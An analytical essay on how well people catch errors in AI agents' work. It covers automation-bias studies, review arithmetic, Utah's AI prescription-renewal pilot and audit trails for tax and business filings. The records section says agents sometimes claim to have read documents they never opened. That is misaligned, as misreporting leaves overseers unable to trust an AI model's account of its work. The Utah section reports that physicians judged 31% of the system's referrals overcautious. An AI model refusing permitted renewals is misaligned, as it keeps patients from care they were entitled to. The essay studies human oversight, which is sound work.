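In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained mistakes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that only one doctor addressed all the faulty drafts. According to epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed two-thirds of the mistakes, in at least a fifth of cases they must have edited the draft but left the mistake in. A correction in one field of a filing is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer read the others.

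In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave medical questions with AI answers to people who had degrees but did not work in medicine, and let them search the web. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating.

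| Reviewers | What they checked | Share wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors | Drafted replies to patients | 4 of 18 | 33% |
| 36 programmers | An agent's code | 2 of 6, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
| 48 graduates | Answers to medical questions | 4 of 8 | 53% |
| 12 technology workers | A web agent's answers | 4 of 8 | 54% |
| 27 radiologists | Suggested mammogram ratings | 12 of 40 | 20% to 46%, by experience |

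These rates aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differed. The programmers had to fix the defect, and they recognized a few more defects than they fixed. The radiologists had to choose the right rating, and even the most experienced did so only 82% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. The graduates chose between two answers, so guessing would have scored 50% when the AI was wrong. They scored much higher than that when the AI was right.

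Reviewers who trace figures to a wage statement should do better on those figures than the radiologists did on mammograms, because the right number is printed on the statement. I expect less improvement on omissions and legal choices, where there is no printed answer to compare. Real signers also have more at stake than volunteers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, so any single percentage is a rough guide. Still, a filing service with no data of its own would be unwise to assume that its staff catch much more than half of the wrong filings.

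The programming study also recorded where the checking went wrong. In 65 of 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required test, but only 35 of those cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of the 35, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realize what it meant. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

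People reviewing a return can make the same mistake. An accountant may add up the expense column again without checking whether the largest expense was personal, and feel no doubt afterward. Dissanayake and colleagues asked the programmers how sure they were that their work met the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the programmers answered 4 or 5 out of 5.

### Why people accept wrong work

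*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistakes that come from automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary information. For example, an accountant leaves the old address in the report even though the baker's new lease is on her desk. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them, as when nobody asks about tips. Experiments mostly measure errors of commission, since it is easy to show people a wrong answer and count who accepts it. These experiments may therefore understate the problem for tax returns, where missing income is a common error.

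Automation bias is partly a reluctance to do extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took more effort, or if they had a favorable attitude toward AI. If users have to repeat a ten-minute interview to correct an address on a filing, some will leave it wrong.

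Professionals checking their own kind of work may be less prone to this bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies and not in four others. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Studies that gave experts a realistic task found weak or no evidence of bias. This is somewhat reassuring for accounting firms, but Biro's doctors and Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing familiar work. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists gave the right rating at most 25% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

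#### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a laboratory version of airport baggage screening. Their volunteers missed 7% of the target objects when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. After a long run of harmless bags, people want stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and they stop searching sooner.

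People can miss many rare targets even when they're told how rare the targets are. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. The students knew that 10% of the images in a block showed a cancerous cell, and they missed 51.1% of those cells.

A reviewer's detection rate may fall as the agent improves. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 returns wrong and the reviewer catches half, leaving 15 wrong. A better agent gets only four wrong, and the reviewer, now used to seeing correct returns, catches one. Clients are much better off with three wrong returns than with 15. But each hour of review now prevents far fewer errors, and a firm that still assumes a 50% detection rate will think it has two wrong returns when it has three.

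Each cell image took seconds to judge, while a tax return takes much longer, so the size of the effect could be quite different for filings. Like the risk of careless approval, this risk is greater for an accountant in March than for the baker with one report a year.

Even a recent failure may not keep people alert for long. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference could be due to chance.

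#### Time pressure and explanations

Research doesn't clearly show that hurried reviewers miss more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as conflicting and suggests that the effect depends on the task. In a separate study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair, so these averages can't show that five more minutes of looking would have helped. Reviewers need enough time to open the documents, but extra time won't help if they spend it rereading the agent's summary.

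Fluent explanations could plausibly make human checking worse, because a confident paragraph sounds as if someone has checked it. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified no studies that tested this directly, but there is related evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice. In the second of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

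One study compared three ways of summarizing an agent's work. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 with a short text linked to evidence, and 15 with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

Suppose the agent explains part of a filing by writing, "I deducted $1,000 for your home office, using the standard rate of $5 per square foot for 200 square feet." The rate and multiplication are right, but the office must be used only for business, and the baker's niece slept in that room for five months. The explanation prompts the baker to check the arithmetic, which was never in doubt. The agent would have helped her more by writing, "I assumed that nobody used this room for anything else."

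### Which remedies help

#### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who commits to her own answer first has something to compare with the agent's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people from the US Military Academy and the general public on an identification task. Participants answered, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. They switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are low compared with the radiologists', but the tasks were too different for the comparison to be strong evidence. The design also couldn't measure errors of omission.

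The full remedy would require the accountant to prepare the return herself, which defeats the purpose of the agent. In a quicker version, the baker spends a few minutes before opening the draft writing down how many income documents she received, who manages the company and roughly what refund she expects. If she expected $800 and the draft shows $3,400, she has a reason to look further. This method catches only errors in things she thought to predict, and it would miss an error of $50.

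#### Linking each field to its source

Links to evidence save reviewers time, but they may not help them find more errors. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the agent's requirements and assumptions to highlighted evidence, and compared it with the ordinary record of the agent's steps. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 77%.

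Based on the published averages, that gain came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display also raised their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With 12 participants, these figures are imprecise, but they give little support for links as a way to catch errors.

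*HoT* (2025) found a similar weakness when 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with matching facts highlighted in the question and the answer. The students took about 47 seconds per answer. They accepted 84% of the correct answers but caught only 55% of the incorrect ones. The highlights tended to make people believe the answer was correct.

Links to sources should help a reviewer more with a tax return than with a web search, because she can quickly compare $41,250 on the form with $41,250 on the wage statement. But following links won't lead her to a second wage statement that the agent never opened, so she also needs a list of the documents that aren't linked to any field.

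#### Highlighting uncertainty

Software can also mark the parts of a filing that the model is unsure about. In a study of 192 people, Villavicencio and colleagues compared three versions of this with showing no uncertainty. Coloring uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step of the reasoning reduced checking. Participants clicked on the AI's links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without the scores, and searched the web less. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, and neither accuracy nor time taken differed reliably between them.

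One likely reason is that models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so the highlights were in the wrong places. Another is that people may treat unhighlighted items as safe. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a related trade-off in medicine, where withholding some of the AI's predictions reduced overall harm but increased missed cases.

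For filings, I trust "no document supports this figure" more than "82% confident", because ordinary code can verify the first statement. Someone should also check a few fields or filings that the software didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in the US food benefit program and assumed that the AI could not detect some kinds of error. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised that number to 27.

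#### Planting errors

A firm can counter the rare-error effect by slipping known errors into a reviewer's work and telling her afterward whether she caught them. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on an app where users compete to label medical images. About a third of the images were practice images, on which users learned the right answer. The rest were ordinary images, a fifth of which showed cancerous cells. When a fifth of the practice images were cancerous too, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the ordinary images. When half of the practice images were cancerous, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

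The programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

If a third of a reviewer's files are fakes with planted errors, she checks 50 of them for every 100 real returns, and her workload rises by half. A firm would surely use fewer, though the effect might be smaller. It would also have to investigate the extra false alarms and make sure no planted error reached the IRS.

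Planted errors also measure the detection rate better than a random sample does when real errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A firm needs dozens of planted errors to get a useful measurement, and they have to include deletions as well as wrong numbers, because a test with only wrong numbers measures how well staff spot typing mistakes.

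#### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers usually find more errors than one, but fewer than they would if their misses were unrelated, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, students looked for planted errors in a spreadsheet. Individuals found about 63% and groups of three about 83%. If their misses had been unrelated, groups of three would have found 95%.

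The rule for combining reviewers' opinions also matters. When the students in the blood-cell experiment missed more than half of the rare cancerous cells, taking a majority vote of seven made the misses more common. If three reviewers each independently miss 51.1% of errors, a majority vote misses 51.6%. If one objection is enough to stop a filing, they miss only about 13%, but they also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of correct filings, the three together will stop about 27% of them.

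Epping and colleagues asked users how likely it was that a cell was cancerous, averaged nine answers and corrected the average using images with known answers. The miss rate was about 9%, compared with 28% for a majority of nine yes-or-no votes, and the false alarm rate was only about 3%. A firm is unlikely to pay nine accountants to read one return, but asking a single reviewer how likely it is that something is wrong adds almost no work. A reviewer who answers 30% could pass the return to a colleague.

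The second reviewer could also be software. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that the best AI system caught 71, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak didn't count false alarms. On Brazilian tax filings, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, found that an agent caught only 20 of 45 defects whose wording had changed, while an updated fixed rule would have caught all 45.

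A second reviewer takes about as much time as the first if both do the same job. The second, like an AI reviewer, should probably work from the original documents instead of the agent's explanation. After a short conversation with the baker, the second reviewer can write down what she expects to find on the return before she opens it.

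## Deciding how much to check

A firm with 1,000 returns to file can have someone review all of them, only those its software flags, or a random sample. It can also use staged release, reviewing everything at first and checking less as evidence of accuracy builds up. The firm can use simple arithmetic to work out how many wrong returns each option lets through and when more checking is worth the money.

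### How many errors remain

Suppose a share *e* of an agent's filings is wrong, a person reviews a random share *s* of all the filings, and her detection rate is *d*. The wrong filings she looks at make up *es* of the total, and she catches *esd*. If someone corrects every error she catches, the remaining error rate is

e − esd = e(1 − sd).

Claude Opus 5.5 got 36% of returns wrong in the TaxLab test. At that rate, 100 returns would include 36 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong returns she checks would catch about 29 if she reviewed all 100, leaving 7.2% of the returns wrong. If she reviewed half, she would catch about 14, leaving 21.6% wrong. An 80% detection rate is high compared with the results of experiments on human reviewers. At 50%, even full review would leave 18% of the returns wrong.

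The share of errors caught is the share of returns reviewed (*s*) multiplied by the detection rate (*d*), so reviewing every return with a 50% detection rate leaves as many errors as reviewing 62.5% of them with an 80% rate. A firm with limited hours has to choose between reading every return quickly and reading fewer carefully. Suppose it has 1,000 minutes for 100 returns. If ten minutes of review catches 50% of errors and 20 minutes catches 80%, it should spend ten minutes on each return. But if ten minutes is too short to open the source documents and catches only 20%, spending 20 minutes on half the returns will catch twice as many errors. The firm can find out which is true by planting errors in returns, varying the review time, and measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

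If software picks the returns to review, *s* in the formula becomes the share of *wrong* returns that the software flags. If it flags 40 of the 100 returns, including 70% of the wrong ones, and the detection rate is 80%, then 15.8% of returns are still wrong after review, compared with 24.5% if the reviewer had picked 40 at random.

Flagging makes better use of her time, but nobody has looked at 11 of the 16 wrong returns that remain. The firm wouldn't learn this from reviewing the flagged returns, however carefully. If she also checked six of the 60 unflagged returns at random, she would find about one wrong return, a warning that the flags are missing many errors.

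### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing one filing is worth the cost if

e × d × L > c,

where *L* is the avoidable loss from a wrong filing and *c* is the cost of the review. The left side is the chance that the filing is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer notices, times what she saves by noticing.

Only avoidable losses count toward the value of a review. When the baker's agent left out $10,000 of income, a review would have saved her only the $440 penalty and some interest, because she owed the $2,200 in tax anyway. If 36% of similar returns had such an error and the reviewer caught half of those errors, a review would save an average of $79 in penalties. That would pay for about half an hour of an accountant's time, assuming a rate of $150 an hour.

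This calculation also assumes that the IRS finds every error. If it finds one in 20, the expected penalty falls to $22 and the review is worth only $4 to the baker. Yet the same review would bring in an average of $376 in tax that would otherwise go unpaid. People who count only their own losses will check much less than the public would want, which is a good reason for the law to require review even when it costs the client more than it saves. The baker has a stronger incentive to catch errors that raise the tax bill. If the agent misses a deduction worth $2,200, catching it saves the baker the whole amount, and the IRS may never point it out.

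Reviewing filings takes the reviewer's time, and she will sometimes question a correct filing, which somebody then has to investigate. A filing may also miss its deadline while it waits for her review.

### What a clean sample proves

A firm can estimate the error rate of everything it files by reviewing a random sample. If 5% of filings contain errors, the chance that 59 randomly chosen filings are all correct is 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 4.8%, and the chance is smaller if the error rate is higher. A firm that checks 59 filings and finds no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 5%.

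To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the firm needs to check 299 filings and find no errors. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the 299th power, or just under 5%. When a sample has no errors, dividing three by the number of filings checked approximates the upper limit on the error rate. If the firm wants to allow for one error in the sample, it has to check 93 filings for a 5% limit or 473 for a 1% limit.

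These numbers hold only if the firm picks the filings at random, decides on the sample size in advance and doesn't change its process along the way. The errors must also be independent, and the reviewer must catch every one. If she catches 80% of wrong filings, the firm needs 74 and 373 clean filings instead of 59 and 299. If she catches 50%, it needs 119 and 598.

Checking a sample of filings, even if it finds no errors, does little for customers whose filings are not in the sample. If a service submits 10,000 filings and 1% are wrong, a sample of 299 will contain about three of the 100 wrong filings. The check helps the other 97 customers only if their errors share a cause with those the reviewer found. For example, if the reviewer finds that the agent used last year's fee for one state, the service can search for every other filing with the same fee.

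The count of clean returns has to restart when the process changes. Suppose a firm reviews 200 clean returns, the vendor replaces the model, and the next 99 are clean too. Only 99 of the firm's 299 clean returns came from the model it now uses, and those support an error rate below about 3%. If the firm files 40 returns a week, it would need more than seven weeks to reach 299 again, so it would never get there if the vendor updated the model every month. The firm can partly make up for this by running old cases with known answers through the new model, but those cases can't test how the model handles a new tax law.

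### Staged release in Utah

Utah has tested staged release on prescription renewals. Doctronic, a health technology startup, runs an AI system that can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs and how well the medicine is working. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

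State law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals. Utah agreed not to enforce some of its rules for 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the system went live in January 2026.

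Later pilots have similar stages but stricter tests. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the targets for agreement between physicians and Legion Health's AI system, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Nolla Health's system diagnoses and treats mild acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages for pilots of that kind, in which the system must not miss any "hard stop," a condition such as pregnancy that requires referring the patient to a person.

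| | Doctronic, as signed | Legion Health | Pilots like Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked before release | All renewals for the first 250 patients | First 250 requests | All prescriptions, by two physicians |
| Agreement needed to advance | No minimum given | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Checked soon after release | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Weekly physician reviews |
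| Checked in the long run | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

Legion can pass its first test with four disagreements in 250 requests, an observed rate of 1.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. This is a reasonable standard for moving to a stage in which physicians still look at every request, but it would be a weak one for ending review.

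Utah has since tightened Doctronic's first stage. Each group of medications now advances separately, once 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office approves. The old rule would have spread 250 patients over about 190 drugs, so physicians could have seen many renewals of a common blood pressure pill and none of a rarer drug. With nine groups, for example, physicians would check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advanced.

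For the pilot's second phase, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for 1,000 patients. If the state accepted the lower figure, physicians would check about 100 of those patients' renewals instead of all of them.

The long-run 5% sample gives a small service few cases to review. If Doctronic renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month, the sample would contain 100. If 1% of renewals were wrong, the sample would miss all 20 errors in more than a third of months. At 200 renewals a month, it would contain ten. Setting a minimum number of reviews would be more informative than setting a percentage.

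#### Which drugs need more checking

Utah also varies the checking by drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the pilot excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state has since removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the pilot.

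The line around laboratory monitoring is blurrier than that list suggests. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is on the approved list, although the office notes in the same memo that kidney tests are relevant to it. The office also proposed extra safeguards for several approved drugs:

- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" would go to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that.
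- The system could never renew a short, tapering course of steroids on its own. Long-term prednisone patients would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.

The cost formula supports this approach. Assume that 1% of renewals are wrong, a physician catches 80% of those, and each two-minute review costs $5 of her time. If a wrong renewal of an allergy pill causes $50 of harm on average, each review of an allergy pill renewal prevents an average of 40 cents of harm. If a wrong renewal of a blood thinner causes $20,000 of harm, each review prevents an average of $160. Reviewing blood thinner renewals would be worth the cost even if only one in 3,000 were wrong.

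These averages do not show who pays for the checking. Medical Economics (2026) reported that patients pay $4 per renewal, so on these assumptions Doctronic loses money whenever a physician spends two minutes on one. Doctronic therefore has a financial reason to reach the later phases, however much harm a wrong renewal might do.

#### What the physicians found

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, she wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the system recommended it.

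The 97% figure needs careful interpretation because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. Nobody rechecked the 91% of cases the first physician had approved to see whether that physician had missed something. For safety, the more cautious rule would be to treat either physician's objection as a reason to stop.

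The physicians also judged the renewals from information the AI had gathered. The state's memo gives the example of a patient on an antidepressant who was recently diagnosed with bipolar disorder and doesn't mention it. The AI and the physician could agree on that renewal and both be wrong. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

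The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. So out of 100 requests, about nine went to a physician unnecessarily, and physicians initially wanted more information on six or seven that the AI would have renewed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

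Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail Legion's 98% test, though the comparison is a little unfair because Doctronic covers many more kinds of drugs. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging about the AI, but the disagreement among physicians weakens the test. If two competent physicians differ on several renewals in 100, their agreement with the AI can't show that fewer than one in 100 is wrong.

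In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reported serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

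#### The dispute over the later phases

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected on medical grounds that every refill requires a fresh judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on a poor treatment for years. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

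The state refused to suspend the pilot the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That is a good argument against suspension during the first phase, but it doesn't support the third phase, in which physicians will review only a sample. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected to this shift, warning that human review "becomes episodic rather than continuous."

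The better argument for the later phases is a comparison with current practice. The state's memo describes ordinary clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, from the pharmacy's own records. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine, and a cautious system could make that harm worse. If the alternative is a hurried approval or no renewal at all, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be an improvement.

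The memo acknowledges, though, that a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, and that data on how closely doctors review refills are limited. Without an error rate for ordinary renewals, neither side can show that the AI is safer or more dangerous than current practice. The state could largely resolve this by having the same independent physicians grade a few hundred ordinary renewals alongside Doctronic's, without telling them which were which.

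In the same memo, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or have the patient talk to a clinician. It recommended encouraging patients to do one or the other instead of requiring it, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This keeps the service open to people who may need it most, but if a patient declines both and leaves out a diagnosis, the reviewing physician still won't see it.

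Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the drugs are low risk, but warned that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to much broader use. She has also said that vendors may change a tool significantly without the same scrutiny it first received. Doctronic's review schedule allows this, because it counts patients or prescriptions and doesn't restart when the company changes the system. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals after it makes overcautious decisions. Such a change could help patients, but the earlier reviews would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use.

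Some critics of AI prescribing object mainly to the lack of a general test for it. Eric Bressman, a medical professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah had in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human. He and other experts would accept AI prescribing if it met standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

About seven months into the program, physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal before release. The first 12-month term ran until October 2026, and the state's office said it had yet to decide whether to continue. The wider program has kept growing, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

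If Doctronic wrongly renews a prescription and the renewal isn't in the later samples, the patient may not learn of the mistake from her own doctor. Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). It sends the refill to Surescripts, where the doctor's record system can pick it up, and leaves it to the patient to tell her doctor.

### Ranking risks in tax work

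Tax firms have no equivalent of Utah's agreement, but a former IRS commissioner has proposed a way to rank their risks. The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* lists 15 risks for preparers in five layers. From bottom to top, the layers are technical failures (such as misreading a wage statement), failures of professional practice, legal problems, business problems and workforce problems. An error at the bottom does more damage as it moves up, so firms should put most of their effort into the lowest layers.

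A firm would first define what its AI tool may do, then pick the risks that apply, rank them and match the controls to the ranking. A tool that only summarizes documents needs less checking than one that suggests deductions. The former commissioner would let a tool summarize documents first, and let it draft tax positions only after the firm had tested its method for verifying them. This approach stages release by task, whereas Utah's stages depend mainly on the number of cases. Tax authorities would also sort their risks into three tiers and have to deal with the top tier before launch.

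The framework can help a firm decide which tools to allow, but it ranks tools rather than individual returns, and two clients' returns from the same tool can carry very different risks. The framework also gives no general formula for how many returns to check or what error rate to accept, so a firm has to set both itself.

IRS guidance requires practitioners to review everything, which fixes *s* at 100% but leaves *d* open. An accountant with a risk-based policy therefore mostly decides how long to spend on each part of a return. A service that files annual reports usually has more freedom, but whoever signs must still be able to make the declaration truthfully.

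### A policy for three filings

The cost formula gives quite different results for three filings the baker might need. The 36% figure comes from TaxLab, and the other inputs are assumptions, including hourly costs of $40 for a filing service's employee and $150 for an accountant.

| Filing | Chance it is wrong | Detection rate | Avoidable loss | Average saving from review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
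| Annual report with no changes | 2% | 80% | $100 | $1.60 | $2 (3 minutes) |
| Change of company officers | 5% | 80% | $5,000 | $200 | $10 (15 minutes) |
| Complex tax return | 36% | 50% | $1,500 | $270 | $150 (1 hour) |

**The routine annual report.** An employee's review of every report costs slightly more than it saves, so the filing service should rely mainly on software and the business owner. Software compares the report with last year's and with the state's record. The owner, in this case the baker, confirms her addresses and managers, which takes a minute and catches the mistakes an employee couldn't see.

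The service should still review the first reports from each state before filing them, since each state has its own form. It would need 14,950 reports without errors to support a claim that the error rate is below 1% in each of 50 states, or 2,950 to support a claim that it is below 5%. For a mistake that costs about $100, the smaller number is probably enough to start with. After that, the service could check a random sample every month. If it finds an error, it should look for other reports affected by the same cause and go back to reviewing every report from that state. It should also return to full review when the state changes its form or the vendor changes the model.

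A wrong entry in a change-of-officers filing could let a former manager keep dealing with the bank, or let somebody take control of a company by removing its real manager from the record. An employee should review every such filing before submission, and no standing permission should cover it. The employee should ask for a document, such as a signed resignation or a decision by the owners, and contact the departing manager using details from the old record. A message to an email address that the agent has just entered would not confirm that the manager is leaving.

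A second reviewer is worth paying for here. After the first reviewer has caught 80% of the errors, 1% of the filings are still wrong. A second who catches 80% of those saves another $40 per filing on average, for $10 of work. A third would save only $8, which is less than the review costs. The second reviewer will save less if she tends to miss the same errors as the first, so she should contact the people involved herself instead of rereading the form.

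**The complex return.** Suppose the baker also has a rental flat and a foreign bank account. An accountant has to review the whole return, and on these assumptions an hour of her time saves more than it costs. The formula can also help her divide that hour. Failing to report a foreign account can bring a penalty of more than $10,000. If there is a 5% chance that the agent has mishandled the account and she would catch 80% of such mistakes, checking it is worth about $400. Rechecking a $30 interest payment is worth almost nothing unless it reveals an account that the agent missed.

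She should therefore start with the foreign account, the large deductions and anything new since last year, and look for missing income before she proofreads small figures. She should also trace a few randomly chosen small figures to their sources, because her idea of which parts are risky may be wrong. If one doesn't match, she has a reason to spend more than the hour and trace the rest.

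## Records and corrections after submission

Under the assumptions above, about one change-of-officers filing in 500 would still be wrong after two reviewers had checked it. To find the mistake later, someone needs a record of what the agent did and a reason to look at that record. Correcting the mistake takes a legal procedure, and some procedures undo much less than others.

### What to keep

In the baker's annual report, the agent took her remark "he's out of it now" to mean that her brother had stopped being a manager. If he objects a year later, a useful record would contain six things:

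| Part of the record | In the baker's case | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Her request to file the report, with the date | Did she ask for this filing? |
| Facts and sources | The lease, her remark, and her answer when the screen asked about her brother | Did the mistake start with her, a document or the agent? |
| Version submitted | The exact file the state received | Did the agent send what she approved? |
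| Approval | Who clicked, when, and what the screen displayed | Did she have a chance to notice? |
| Official receipt | The state's confirmation number and time | When did the report arrive, and did the state accept it? |
| Later changes | Any amendment, who asked for it and why | What was on the register on a given day? |

Ordinary software should save each item as it happens. An agent's own account, written afterward, is weaker evidence, because agents sometimes claim to have read documents they never opened. Even a complete record would show only that the baker said the brother had left, without proving it.

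The law doesn't clearly require anyone to keep all of this. In *AI compliance*, a discussion of financial firms and other regulated businesses, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) say that regulators mostly apply their existing record-keeping rules to AI. A firm may have to keep AI output that serves as evidence of a compliance process, but may not have to keep a draft that somebody edits and saves elsewhere. If a filing contains an error, though, the agent's discarded draft may be the only evidence of whether the agent or the person editing it introduced the error. Some firms keep AI material for longer just in case. One of the discussion's four speakers works for Smarsh, which sells archiving software.

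### Docusign's proposal for an audit trail

In July 2026, the electronic-signature company Docusign urged US secretaries of state to move toward a standard audit trail for filings that agents prepare. The trail would be a separate, machine-readable file alongside the filing that a judge could also follow. Its five layers would start with the rules the agent followed and end with the final entry in the state's register. It would record the agent's inputs, its outputs and the decisions people made, but not the model's internal workings. Docusign argues that the trail should be kept outside the model, with independent validation.

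Docusign gives the example of a business owner who discovers that an AI agent has replaced her company's officers and registered agent without her consent. With an audit trail, state staff could see the AI agent's sources, the document it submitted and who approved it. Otherwise, they would have to reconstruct events from memory while her business waited.

The trail would help most if the owner's own agent had misunderstood her, or if her filing service had approved the wrong change. It would help much less against a thief who hijacks the company with his own agent, because he also controls the inputs to the log and can make it show an approval in the owner's name. To catch him, the state would have to verify the approver's identity or check with the officers already on the register.

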